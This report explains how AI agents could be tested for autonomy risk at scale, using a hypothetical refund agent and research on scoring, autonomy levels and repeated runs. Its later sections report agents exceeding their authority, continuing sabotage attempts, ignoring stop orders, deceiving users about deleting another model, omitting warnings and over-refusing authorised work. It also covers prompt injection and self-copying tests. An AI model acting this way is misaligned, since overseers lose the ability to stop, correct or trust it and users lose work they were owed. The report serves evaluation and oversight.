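# Testing AI agents for autonomy risks at a scale of tens of thousands of agents a year

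## What an AI agent is, how one is tested, and what tens of thousands a year would mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act over many steps. It can send an email, change a record, run a program or make a payment, and then continue from the result. A chatbot gives a person text and leaves them to act on it. Companies use agents for customer support, sales, programming and office administration, and many of these agents start work when an email arrives or a database changes, without anyone approving each step. Testing an agent for autonomy risk means looking for consequential actions that no person directed or approved, before they cause harm. Evaluators have tested a few well-known systems in depth. Whether they could do the same for tens of thousands of agents a year depends first on what they count as one agent.

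Researchers disagree about what counts as an AI agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats it as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more directly it acts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a public database of prominent agents, instead uses thresholds to decide what counts. Among other things, a system must reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and have write access to a computer. The index also excludes systems built for a single narrow job. A programme concerned with autonomy risk would have to include these systems, because a narrow agent with access to a payment system can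 still lose a great deal of money.

### A refund agent and its test

A shop might, for example, let an AI agent handle refunds. A customer emails to say that a kettle arrived broken and asks for £38 back. The model, which by itself only takes in and produces text, receives the email along with the shop's standing instructions to refund damaged goods within 30 days and pass anything above £100 to a manager. It produces a request to look up the order. The scaffold, the software around the model, recognises the request, looks up the order and returns the result to the model. The model's next output requests a payment of £38, and the following output requests an email to the customer. The model then produces a closing message, and the scaffold stops.

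The mailbox, the order database and the payment system are the agent's tools. Its permissions determine what those tools will accept. If the payment system rejects payments above £100, that limit holds whatever text the model produces, whereas a limit that appears only in the standing instructions holds only as long as the model follows them.

To test this agent, an evaluator puts it in an environment made up of a mailbox full of invented customers, an invented order database and a payment system that moves no money. In one test task, a customer might email to ask for the £38 and falsely add that the manager has already agreed to £400 for the inconvenience. The harness, the software that conducts the test, starts a fresh copy of the environment, delivers the email, lets the agent work until the scaffold stops it, and saves everything the agent read, wrote and did. Each attempt is called a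 run, and the saved record is its transcript. A grader then decides whether the run shows the behaviour being tested for. A few lines of code can check the ledger for a payment above £100, but a person or another model has to read the transcript to judge whether the agent misled the customer about the manager's consent.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses the same parts. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a scaffold as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling. Many of the Institute's agent tasks are "Capture the Flag" challenges, in which the agent has to find a "flag" in a target computer system, so the harness can score success automatically. The Institute uses models to grade answers to open-ended questions. Domain experts write the rubrics, and the Institute calibrates the models' marks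 against those of human experts.

One run is weak evidence of how an agent will perform. Toner and colleagues asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In earlier attempts, the same agent had once found the right book at the wrong branch and once got both right. Agents have become far more capable since 2024, but one cause of this variation remains. The same model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can produce different outputs from the same input, as *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, points out. An assessment therefore needs many runs per agent, so a large number of runs does not imply a large number of agents.

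### What counts as one agent

The configuration is the best unit for a testing programme. It consists of a model, a scaffold, a set of tools, a set of permissions and a set of standing instructions, and changing any of these makes a different agent. The main advantage of this definition is that an operator can write down all five parts before a test begins.

Lawyers may want to count agents differently. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law will sometimes have to impose consequences on AI systems themselves, and that a sanction deters only if it falls on whatever has the goals that led to the harm. Its example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna is punished whenever Betty does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, this does not deter her. If both twins are happy so long as either prospers, punishing one deters neither. The law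 should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and one in the second, although they look the same from outside.

Goals are a poor basis for a test schedule, though they may be the right basis for liability. An evaluator would have to know an agent's goals before deciding what to test, but the test is partly meant to help identify those goals. Arbel and colleagues concede that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Scheduling tests by configuration also has difficulties, which the hard cases show.

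Suppose the shop sets up a second refund agent with the same model but also gives it access to the supplier accounts. These count as two different agents because the second can do damage that the first cannot. Staufer and colleagues explain that safety-critical behaviour emerges from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. The AI Security Institute lists new tools among the changes after release that could call for another test.

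The rule makes the count grow quickly. An agent with ten optional tools has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible sets of tools, and a choice among five models brings the total to 5,120 configurations. Nine of the 30 products in the Index explicitly let users pick models from several providers. A sensible count would include only the configurations that somebody deploys. Even then, under a strict reading of the rule, correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would create a new agent, so a working programme would need a list of the changes that matter, such as a different model, an added tool or a higher payment limit.

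Much of the evidence about one agent may also apply to another, even if the two are counted separately. Almost all the products in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so, as Staufer and colleagues observe, evaluators could concentrate on understanding a handful of models. What they learned about a model would partly apply to each agent built on it, but would not show what an agent can do with a particular set of tools and permissions.

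One configuration with 10,000 running copies is one agent with 10,000 instances. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) instead takes the instance as its unit and proposes an identifier for, say, a single chat session. That suits an investigator tracing a payment to the session that sent it, but an evaluator wants to know how a configuration tends to behave, and every fresh copy can supply evidence about that. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026), a paper on how networks should identify agents, similarly distinguishes the logical agent from its current running presence. Instances are also a less practical unit, because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, and according to *AI Identity* nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to particular hardware.

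The number of copies still matters for risk. If a fault appears once in 10,000 refunds and each copy handles one refund a day, a single copy will show it about once in 27 years, while 10,000 copies together will show it about once a day.

**An agent that calls sub-agents.** The refund agent might pass disputed cases to a helper that examines photographs of the damage. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) treats such helpers as separate instances, each with its own identifier and a verifiable link to the parent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also proposes identifiers that could link sub-agents' activities to the agent that created them. These identifiers would help trace an action after an incident, but counting every helper as an agent to test would greatly increase the total. For example, Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model whose developer advertises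 swarms of up to 100 sub-agents on one complex task.

Whether the helper counts as a separate agent should depend on who can start it. If only the refund agent's scaffold can start it, the helper is part of the refund agent's configuration, and each run tests the two together. If the warranty department also uses the helper directly, it is also a separate agent. If the helper is another company's service, it is a tool from the shop's point of view, and the shop may not know when the other company changes it.

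Arbel and colleagues imagine a difficult case for this rule. A household assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection, and the copies work with agents built on other companies' models. Together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Under the configuration rule, the copies are instances of one agent and the outside services are its tools. This gives a clear count, but the harm arises from the interaction among the systems, so a test of the assistant alone could miss it. The test environment would have to include the other agents or something that behaves like them.

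The definition is weakest for an agent that rewrites its own memory. The *Zero-Trust* framework treats memory and interaction history as part of the instance, which gives a convenient rule for counting. Memory that every copy starts with belongs to the standing instructions, and anything a copy adds later belongs to that copy. But a refund agent may store a note that managers approve goodwill payments for regular customers, and on later runs the note works as a new instruction. Ten thousand copies with separate notes can come to behave in 10,000 different ways while the register still lists one agent.

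Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its planks are replaced one by one. They find no settled answer to how much an agent can change and still be the same agent. An evaluator can leave that question open and state when the assessment holds, for example only while the operator clears the memory every week, or only until the stored notes exceed a certain length.

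Most operators reach a model through an API, a network address to which their software sends requests. If the supplier puts a different model behind that address, the operator has a new agent, even if nobody notices. The change need not be deceptive. In its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) promoted a design that keeps the surrounding software separate from any one family of models, so that "every model is substitutable".

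Researchers also worry that a supplier might covertly replace the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers suppliers that serve a compressed version of the model, mix in answers from another model, or recognise test questions and treat them differently. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes the mixed case mathematically. The supplier answers each request with a substitute model with probability ρ, independently of the other requests, and an auditor who sees only the returned text tries to detect the substitution. Detection is hard when ρ is small, because most answers are genuine.

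An agent makes many requests in one run, so even a small ρ can make it likely that the substitute answers at least one of them. If ρ is 5 per cent and a run has 20 requests, the chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. Audits for substitution can also flag honest suppliers by mistake. *API-TAIL* requires that this happen no more than 10 per cent of the time. At that limit, one audit for each of 30,000 agents would raise about 3,000 false alarms a year if every supplier were honest.

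### How many agents evaluators test now

A research group can already carry out tens of thousands of runs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares agents on nine benchmarks, has carried out more than 20,000, but with only nine models. At 300 runs per agent, that many runs would be enough to test about 70 agents.

Government testing covers fewer systems in more depth. The UK's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (dated December 2025 in the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, 2025). That is roughly 15 a year, and 30,000 a year would be 2,000 times as many. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Institute counts models rather than agents and studies each model across several fields, including cyber security, chemistry and biology.

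According to the Institute's early account, a light, automated round of tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round with some manual work takes one to two weeks of testing, and the deepest assessments, with full expert attack teams, can take several weeks. At the time, the Institute thought the science was too young for such evaluations to certify a system as safe.

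Few agents on the market have documented outside testing. Staufer and colleagues found it for three of the 30 products in the 2025 Index: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Only four products had a system card (a developer's published account of a system's tests and risks) that covered the agent and not just the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so they would have missed tests that companies kept private. Still, the 30 products are among the most widely used, and smaller developers are unlikely to have done more testing.

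### How many agents there are

The same Index shows how much a count of agents depends on what qualifies as one. It started with 95 candidates and kept the 30 that met its criteria at the end of 2025. The previous year's AI Agent Index documented 67 systems under different criteria, so the drop does not mean that agents became scarcer. Staufer and colleagues also mention a commercial directory, AIAgentsList.com, with more than 600 entries.

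These are counts of products, some of which are builders that customers use to make their own agents. The Index usually gives a company's builder and its ready-made agents a single entry if they serve similar uses, so one entry can cover a very large number of configurations.

The largest count comes from Microsoft, whose Agent 365 software lets companies track their agents and control what those agents can access. In July 2026, the company reported nearly 40 million registered agents across tens of thousands of companies. A quarter later, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the number at over 50 million, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. Microsoft did not explain in either announcement what counts as a separate agent. If the register lists the same assistant once for every employee who has it, the number of configurations is much smaller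 than 50 million. Microsoft also has an incentive to report a large figure because it sells the software.

A register can also miss agents. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* report found that 29 per cent of employees used agents at work that their employers had not approved. The report also gives the often-repeated figure that more than 80 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents, but that figure counts a company with one agent the same as a company with thousands.

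A single firm's total may be the better guide to how many distinct agents there are. In the July call, Nadella said the clothing company Levi Strauss was bringing more than 1,000 "domain-specific agents" onto one platform. Agents for different domains probably differ in their tools or instructions, so they would count separately here. Thirty companies with that many agents each would have more than 30,000 in total.

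### The reference programme

A worked example with 30,000 agents a year and 300 runs per agent helps estimate the costs and limits of testing at this scale. Both figures are round numbers chosen for the calculation and don't come from any agency's plan. The 300 runs could be 300 different tasks attempted once each, or 60 tasks attempted five times each.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
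|---|---|---|
| Agents assessed in a year | 30,000 | Assumption |
| Runs for each agent | 300 | Assumption |
| Runs in a year | 9 million | 30,000 × 300 |
| Agents finished each day | About 82 | 30,000 ÷ 365 |
| Runs each day | About 24,700 | 9 million ÷ 365 |
| Agents under assessment at any time | About 1,150 | 82 a day, at two weeks each |

The two weeks in the last row are the most time the AI Security Institute allowed for a light round of tests, including checks and reporting. The daily figures assume testing every day of the year. Staff working only on weekdays would have to finish testing about 115 agents a day.

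The example also assumes that every agent gets the same number of runs, that every run finishes and yields a usable transcript, and that each configuration is tested once. The last assumption is optimistic. If an operator changes the model twice in a year, one product counts as three agents and takes three of the 30,000 places. If every operator did this, the programme would cover 10,000 products. The 30,000 places would also be too few for everything now in use. Even if only one in a thousand of the agents in Microsoft's register had a unique configuration, there would be 50,000 to test.

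## Autonomy, and the risks that come with it

A shop's AI agent refunds £38 for a broken kettle without staff reviewing the claim. If staff had to approve each refund, the agent would have less autonomy, even with the same model and tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. On this view, autonomy is a design choice that developers can make separately from the agent's capability.

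Developers only partly control how autonomous an agent is. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats autonomy as emerging in use from the model, the product and the user together. For example, a product may require approval before every action, but a tired user may approve everything without reading it. An evaluator can test the approval step, which is part of the scaffold, but has to make an assumption about how the user will behave.

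Autonomy is separate from capability, since a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. It is also separate from reliability, which is how consistently an agent does what its user wanted. The agent that reserved the wrong library book was unreliable, but the mistake did little harm. The same kind of error becomes an autonomy risk when the action has serious consequences and nobody checks it first.

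In cases of misuse, a person directs the harm. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents' security, lists five routes by which harm can enter an agent's work. Four involve an attacker or tampered material: a malicious user, hidden instructions in a web page or email, a compromised tool, and a contaminated memory. In the fifth, called intrinsic failure, the agent does something unsafe without any attacker, because it handles an ambiguous or high-stakes task badly.

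Autonomy tests are mainly about intrinsic failure, where no person directed the agent's action. Prompt injection, where someone gives the agent hidden instructions, is a borderline case because that person directed the action but had no right to. The shop loses its money either way, so a programme might well test for both, but it should report them separately because the remedies differ.

### Capability, propensity and authority

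The harm an unsupervised agent might do depends on its capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do) and its authority (what its permissions let it do). A high level of just one of these is little indication of the possible harm, as two hypothetical agents illustrate.

A sales agent answers an analyst's questions about a company's figures. It runs on one of the strongest models available, which could probably find its way into a badly defended server. But its database login is read-only, it has no internet connection, and its answers go to the analyst's screen. About the worst it can do is mislead the analyst. An invoice agent pays the same company's suppliers. It runs on a small, cheap model that loses track of long tasks, and it can transfer up to £5,000 at a time. If it handles 200 invoices a day and pays one in 1,000 twice, the company could lose up to £1,000 a day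 on average.

Read-only access can still cause harm. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of how people supervise agents, counts reading data that a task does not require as overreach, such as reading a user's bank activity to help budget for a trip. If the sales agent could also send email, it could leak data from a query it should never have run.

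An evaluator can learn most of an agent's authority from its configuration and much of its capability from tests of the underlying model, but has to run the agent to measure its propensity to misbehave. The AI Security Institute placed models in scenarios as research agents inside AI companies and measured how often they would continue an attempt at sabotage. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. On these figures, switching an agent from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 would have changed its propensity without changing its permissions. The Institute advises caution because models increasingly recognise tests and its scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

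### Levels defined by the user's role

Engineers graded automation by level long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry has a similar scale for self-driving. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user.

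At level 1 the user is an operator. In the shop, a member of staff would handle the claim and ask the agent to find an order or draft a reply. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work with the agent and can take over at any point. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent handles the claim and asks for advice on, say, whether a chipped kettle counts as damaged. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent asks only when it is stuck or when an action needs approval. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency stop. The refund agent belongs at level 4, because its instructions require it to pass anything above £100 to a manager.

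An evaluator can assign a provisional autonomy level in a few minutes from a description of the agent, but the level is a poor guide to the harm the agent could do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool. It is highly autonomous but can do almost nothing. At level 4, the possible harm also depends on whether the agent recognises which actions are consequential and whether the user reads its requests for approval. The programmer Simon Willison thinks constant requests are self-defeating, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention.

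A developer could also claim a lower autonomy level than its agent has. Feng and colleagues suggest checking this by running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then repeating the tasks with increasing user involvement until it reaches a required success rate. That can take five rounds for one agent, which would leave 60 of the reference programme's 300 runs for each round.

### Scoring an agent's code

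Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score autonomy by inspecting the code around the model, using agents built with the open-source framework AutoGen. An inspector searches an agent's code for settings related to five attributes and rates each one as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two of these, actions and environment, determine the agent's possible impact. The other three concern oversight: how the agent's steps are organized (orchestration), when it waits for a person, and what people can observe.

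Suppose the shop had built its refund agent in AutoGen and given it three ready-made tools and a limit of 20 automatic replies. An inspector would score it as follows.

| Attribute | What the inspector looks for | Refund agent | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Whether the agent can run any code it writes or only use ready-made tools | Ready-made tools | Middle |
| Environment | Whether it runs in a container (a walled-off part of the computer) and has a browser | Container, no browser | Lower |
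| Orchestration | A limit on how many times it can reply before stopping | Limit of 20 | Middle |
| Human in the loop | Whether it waits for a person always, only to decide when to finish, or never | Never | Higher |
| Observability | A display for users, logs for developers, or neither | Logs | Middle |

The refund agent gets the highest autonomy score for human involvement, even though it was earlier assigned to level 4 because it refers large claims to a manager. The score doesn't reflect this referral because the AutoGen setting records only whether the software pauses for input, and the referral is a sentence in the agent's standing instructions.

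The environment score also understates the risk. The container stops the agent from altering the computer it runs on, but one of the agent's tools reaches the payment system. Cihon and colleagues found the same problem in real applications, where calls to other systems could give an agent wider access than its settings indicated. All five scores would stay the same if the shop changed the model or raised the payment limit from £100 to £10,000 inside the payment system. Code inspection therefore shows only part of an agent's authority and almost nothing about its capability or propensity.

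Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications in this way. Eight fell into the highest class for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven of those eight also ran without a container's protection. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most on orchestration (0.67) and least on actions (0.30). Actions were harder to score largely because developers add their own tools, which an inspector has to find and interpret. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness because the tools determine much of what an agent can damage.

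The method's main advantage is that nobody has to run the agent. If one inspection took half an hour, 30,000 would take 15,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for nine people. Cihon and colleagues suggest using AI for some of the grading. If the developer shares the code, the scores could help an evaluator choose which agents to test more deeply.

Cihon and colleagues keep their five scores separate, but *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) combines scores into one number for each action an agent might take. A language model gives the action a risk score *s* between 0 and 1 on each of several dimensions, such as privacy or fairness, and each dimension has a weight *u*. With only one context to consider, the combined score is 100 × Σ*us* / Σ*u*. Under the paper's sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead automatically and one that scores above 60 goes to a person.

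An operator who looks only at AURA's total risk score can miss a serious danger. With ten equally weighted dimensions, an action that scores 1 on one dimension and 0.1 on the other nine gets a total of 19, which is low enough for it to go ahead. AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions, and that measure would flag the action for review.

### What a bulk test would look for

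To learn what an agent does when a task becomes awkward, an evaluator has to run the agent and search the transcripts for particular behaviours. The main ones for autonomy risk are exceeding the assigned scope, taking irreversible actions without approval, gaining access or resources the task does not need, continuing after being told to stop, copying itself, and misreporting what it did.

The most developed tests check whether agents stay within the scope of their authority. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, which is based on 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. The researchers sorted the cases by the pressure on the agent and found 14 kinds of pressure, only two of them malicious. They built 286 tasks from the cases and ran them on four models in three scaffolds. According to *DelegationBench* (2026), agents exceeded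 their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, and more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection, so a programme that tested only for attacks would miss much of the problem.

If the reference programme's tasks provoked overreach at the same rates, each agent would overreach in between 32 and 80 of its 300 runs, for a yearly total of about 945,000 to 2.4 million runs. A rule that failed agents for even one violation would fail nearly all of them, so the programme would need to separate trivial overreach, such as tidying a neighbouring folder, from overreach that costs somebody money.

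The wording of the task can greatly change the result. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether programming agents take unrequested actions on harmless jobs, and raises the concern that listing what is off limits in the prompt would turn the test into text matching. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that the test used 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, and that the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent when the researchers removed the statement of scope. Evaluators should therefore use the operator's own instructions without adding boundaries. The result also suggests that operators can prevent a good deal of overreach by stating the scope clearly.

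*DelegationBench* measures when agents ask before taking actions that need approval. Its main finding is that models ask less often when acting than their own judgements suggest they should. It also cites SteerBench-Work, in which models judge an action shown to them and hold up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. An agent can therefore seem overcautious in a questionnaire and still act without asking. A test of irreversible actions should also count needless requests, since an agent that asked about every refund would pass easily without saving the shop any time.

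*ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) tests whether agents seek access that their instructions rule out. Its 30 tasks come from security testing, where a client hires an expert to attack some of its systems and leave others alone. In every task, the agent can reach the goal only by going outside the stated scope. The researchers run each task once without stating a scope, to see whether the agent can carry out the attack, and once with the scope stated. Success in the second run proves a violation. If the agent fails that run, a model reads the transcript to judge whether the agent tried something out of scope. Running both versions distinguishes an agent that respects the boundary from one that is too weak to cross it, but doubles the number of runs.

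In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to check a server's health and, after their first or second command, sent a message ordering them to stop. Half the time the message was in the output of the agent's own command, and half the time it was in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs, and issued about two and a half more commands on average. They acknowledged the message every time it was in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it was in the command output.

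Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs on the same set-up. These models are old and the study was a small one by one person, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Software in the scaffold that ended the run when it detected the halt message worked all 120 times, across six models, and that result is more likely to hold for newer ones. As with the refund agent's payment limit, the control outside the model is more dependable. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, gives revoking a password and closing a connection as further examples of such controls.

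Copying is harder to define, because many agents start sub-agents in their normal work. A grader needs to know how many copies the operator allows and where they may run. Some of this is visible in the code. Cihon and colleagues point out that AutoGen has a feature that can let an agent create sub-agents without limit. To test the behaviour itself, an evaluator could leave a spare server the agent can reach, set a task that would go faster with help, and count the instances still running after the scaffold stops. An agent that reaches its model through an API could copy its scaffold, instructions and passwords but not the model, whose weights stay with the supplier.

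A grader checks for misreporting by comparing the agent's closing message with the rest of the transcript. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, *Fortune*, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. Omissions may be more common than lies. In Munirathinam's experiments, servers sent agents an advisory warning, and in 100 runs no agent passed it on to its operator. The agents may have overlooked the warning rather than withheld it, but the operator would have been uninformed either way.

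### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's study drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' agents that reach Claude through its API. The median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working on its own to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

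People also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. It therefore opposes rules that would require approval for every action.

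Anthropic had Claude examine nearly a million tool calls made by the other companies' agents. About 80 per cent seemed to come from agents with some safeguard, 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved, and 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. The share with a person involved is probably too high, because checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were less involved in complex work (67 per cent of calls) than in the simplest work (87 per cent).

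The averages can mislead an evaluator about a particular agent. Programming accounted for nearly half the calls, and programmers can undo most changes to a file. The refund agent, however, emails a customer on every job, which Anthropic counts as an irreversible action. The study covers only one supplier's models. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

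Anthropic had Claude score risk and autonomy separately, each from 1 to 10, and the two scores often differed. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. But these scores only describe tasks that people chose to delegate. If operators let agents act independently mainly where little can go wrong, high autonomy will look safe in the data even if it would be dangerous elsewhere.

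### Whether risk rises with autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risk increases as people give an agent more control. They rank agents by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's text. At the next three levels, in order, the model chooses between paths, chooses tools, and decides what to do next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

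Mitchell and colleagues argue in part that models make mistakes at every level of autonomy, and that an agent taking many steps can build on an early mistake. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of 50 correct steps in a row is about 61 per cent. Actions that are safe individually can also combine to cause harm, and people tend to trust a system too much when it is usually right. Guardrails cover what their designers foresaw, but an agent that writes its own code can act in ways they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

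The paper's evidence is a review of research, product claims and case studies, organised by values such as privacy and safety. It identifies plausible ways that autonomy could increase risk but does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. It also acknowledges benefits of autonomy, including efficiency, and its objection to building agents applies only to the top level of autonomy.

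Limiting an agent's permissions can reduce its risk without reducing its autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. That danger comes from the agent's access to the account, and a spending cap would reduce it even if nobody supervised the agent. They partly concede this, noting that below the top level of autonomy developers control what code an agent can reach and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. The calculator agent is the extreme case, with full autonomy and hardly any permissions. For a given set of permissions, more autonomy probably does mean more risk, but autonomy is a poor guide to which of two agents with different permissions is more dangerous.

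Permissions must be tight to limit harm, but agents need broad ones to be useful. The refund agent's £100 limit applies to each payment, so an agent that handled 200 claims a day could wrongly pay out £20,000 a day without breaching it. A daily limit would help, but it would delay genuine refunds when a bad delivery of kettles led to many claims. Permissions offer the least protection when agents can run any code they write. Seven of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues examined could do this outside a container, where an agent can do anything its account on the computer is allowed to do.

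## How testing an agent differs from testing a static model

A static test gives a model a fixed input and scores its answer. An agent test gives the model a task and lets it act until the scaffold stops it, so much of what the model reads during the test depends on what it did earlier. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the evaluator of a model asks whether an output is correct, while the evaluator of an agent asks whether the system behaved correctly over time and within its constraints.

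### The refund task in both tests

An evaluator can use the email about the broken kettle, with its false claim that the manager has agreed to £400, in either kind of test. In the static version, the evaluator puts the shop's instructions, the email and the order record into one input and asks what the shop should pay. The model answers £38 and says the larger claim should go to a manager. A program compares this with an answer key and marks it correct. The evaluator can put the same question to 100 models.

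In the agent version, the model starts with only the instructions and the email, and has to find the order itself. Suppose this customer has also bought a coffee machine for £85. The agent searches by surname, opens the wrong order, sees that the delivery was recent and refunds £85. When the simulated customer writes back about the kettle, the agent refunds £38 as well. It never broke the £100 limit or acted on the story about the manager, but the shop has lost £85. The same model could have answered the static question correctly, because the evaluator had already found the right order for it.

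The wrong search did so much damage because the later steps depended on it. In a static test, a wrong answer to question 3 doesn't change question 4, but in a 20-step run, a wrong third step can lead to 17 situations that the evaluator never planned. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that corrected an error partway through a run were between 1.5 and 4 times more likely to succeed. Some of that difference may arise because errors are easier to correct in easier tasks. Still, because agents sometimes recover, multiplying the chances of getting each step right will often underestimate a long run's chance of success.

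The evaluator also has less control over what the test covers. If the false claim about the manager comes in the customer's second email, an agent that closes the case after the first email never sees it. The ledger looks the same as if the agent had seen the claim and rejected it, so the evaluator can tell which happened only by checking the transcript.

An environment also has state, meaning everything stored in it at a given moment. After one run, the order database marks the kettle as refunded. If the harness starts a second run without restoring the database, the agent finds that the shop has already paid and correctly refuses to pay again, but the grader checks for a £38 payment and fails the agent. The harness therefore has to restore the database, the mailbox, any files the agent wrote and any notes in its memory. Even after a perfect reset, dates can change the right answer. If the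 kettle's delivery date is fixed but the agent reads the real clock, the claim will pass the shop's 30-day limit a few weeks after the evaluator writes the task.

Runs of the same task diverge even from identical starting states. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and evaluators can reduce this randomness by setting a control called "temperature" to zero. Some variation remains because servers handle many requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. In a static test, this may change the wording of an answer, but in an agent run, one different word in a search can bring up a different order.

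After an agent run, the evaluator has to examine the changed system as well as the agent's text. For example, an agent may report that it refunded £38 for a kettle when the ledger shows £123 in refunds. A grader that reads only the agent's closing message will miss the error, and so will one that checks only the kettle order, because the mistaken refund is recorded under a coffee machine. To catch unexpected damage, the grader needs to compare the whole environment before and after the run.

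Finally, a result for an agent partly measures its scaffold. A scaffold that showed the model all of the customer's orders might have prevented the mistake, and one that cut off long search results might have made it more likely. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, argues that the scores researchers report for a model are really scores for the model and its "harness" together. Gu and many other researchers use "harness" to mean the scaffold, rather than the software that conducts the test.

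### Measuring repeated runs

Because runs diverge, an evaluator has to repeat each task and decide how to combine the results. Two common measures answer different questions. The chance of at least one success in *k* runs, written pass@*k*, shows whether an agent can do something at all. The chance of success in all *k* runs, written pass^*k*, shows whether people can rely on it. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, then:

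pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

pass^*k* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

The two measures move apart quickly. For a task that an agent completes 60 per cent of the time, the values are:

| Number of runs (*k*) | At least one success | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 22% |
| 5 | 99% | 8% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 1.7% |

An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent could break into a server should use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, since an intruder needs to succeed only once. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds needs it to get every one right. If the agent handles 98 per cent of claims correctly and receives 50 claims a day, the chance of a day without a mistake is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 per cent.

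The best-known result of this kind comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 60 per cent of the shop tasks on a single run, but only about 25 per cent on all of eight runs (pass^8). The model is now old, so the figures are useful mainly as an early example of the gap between the two measures.

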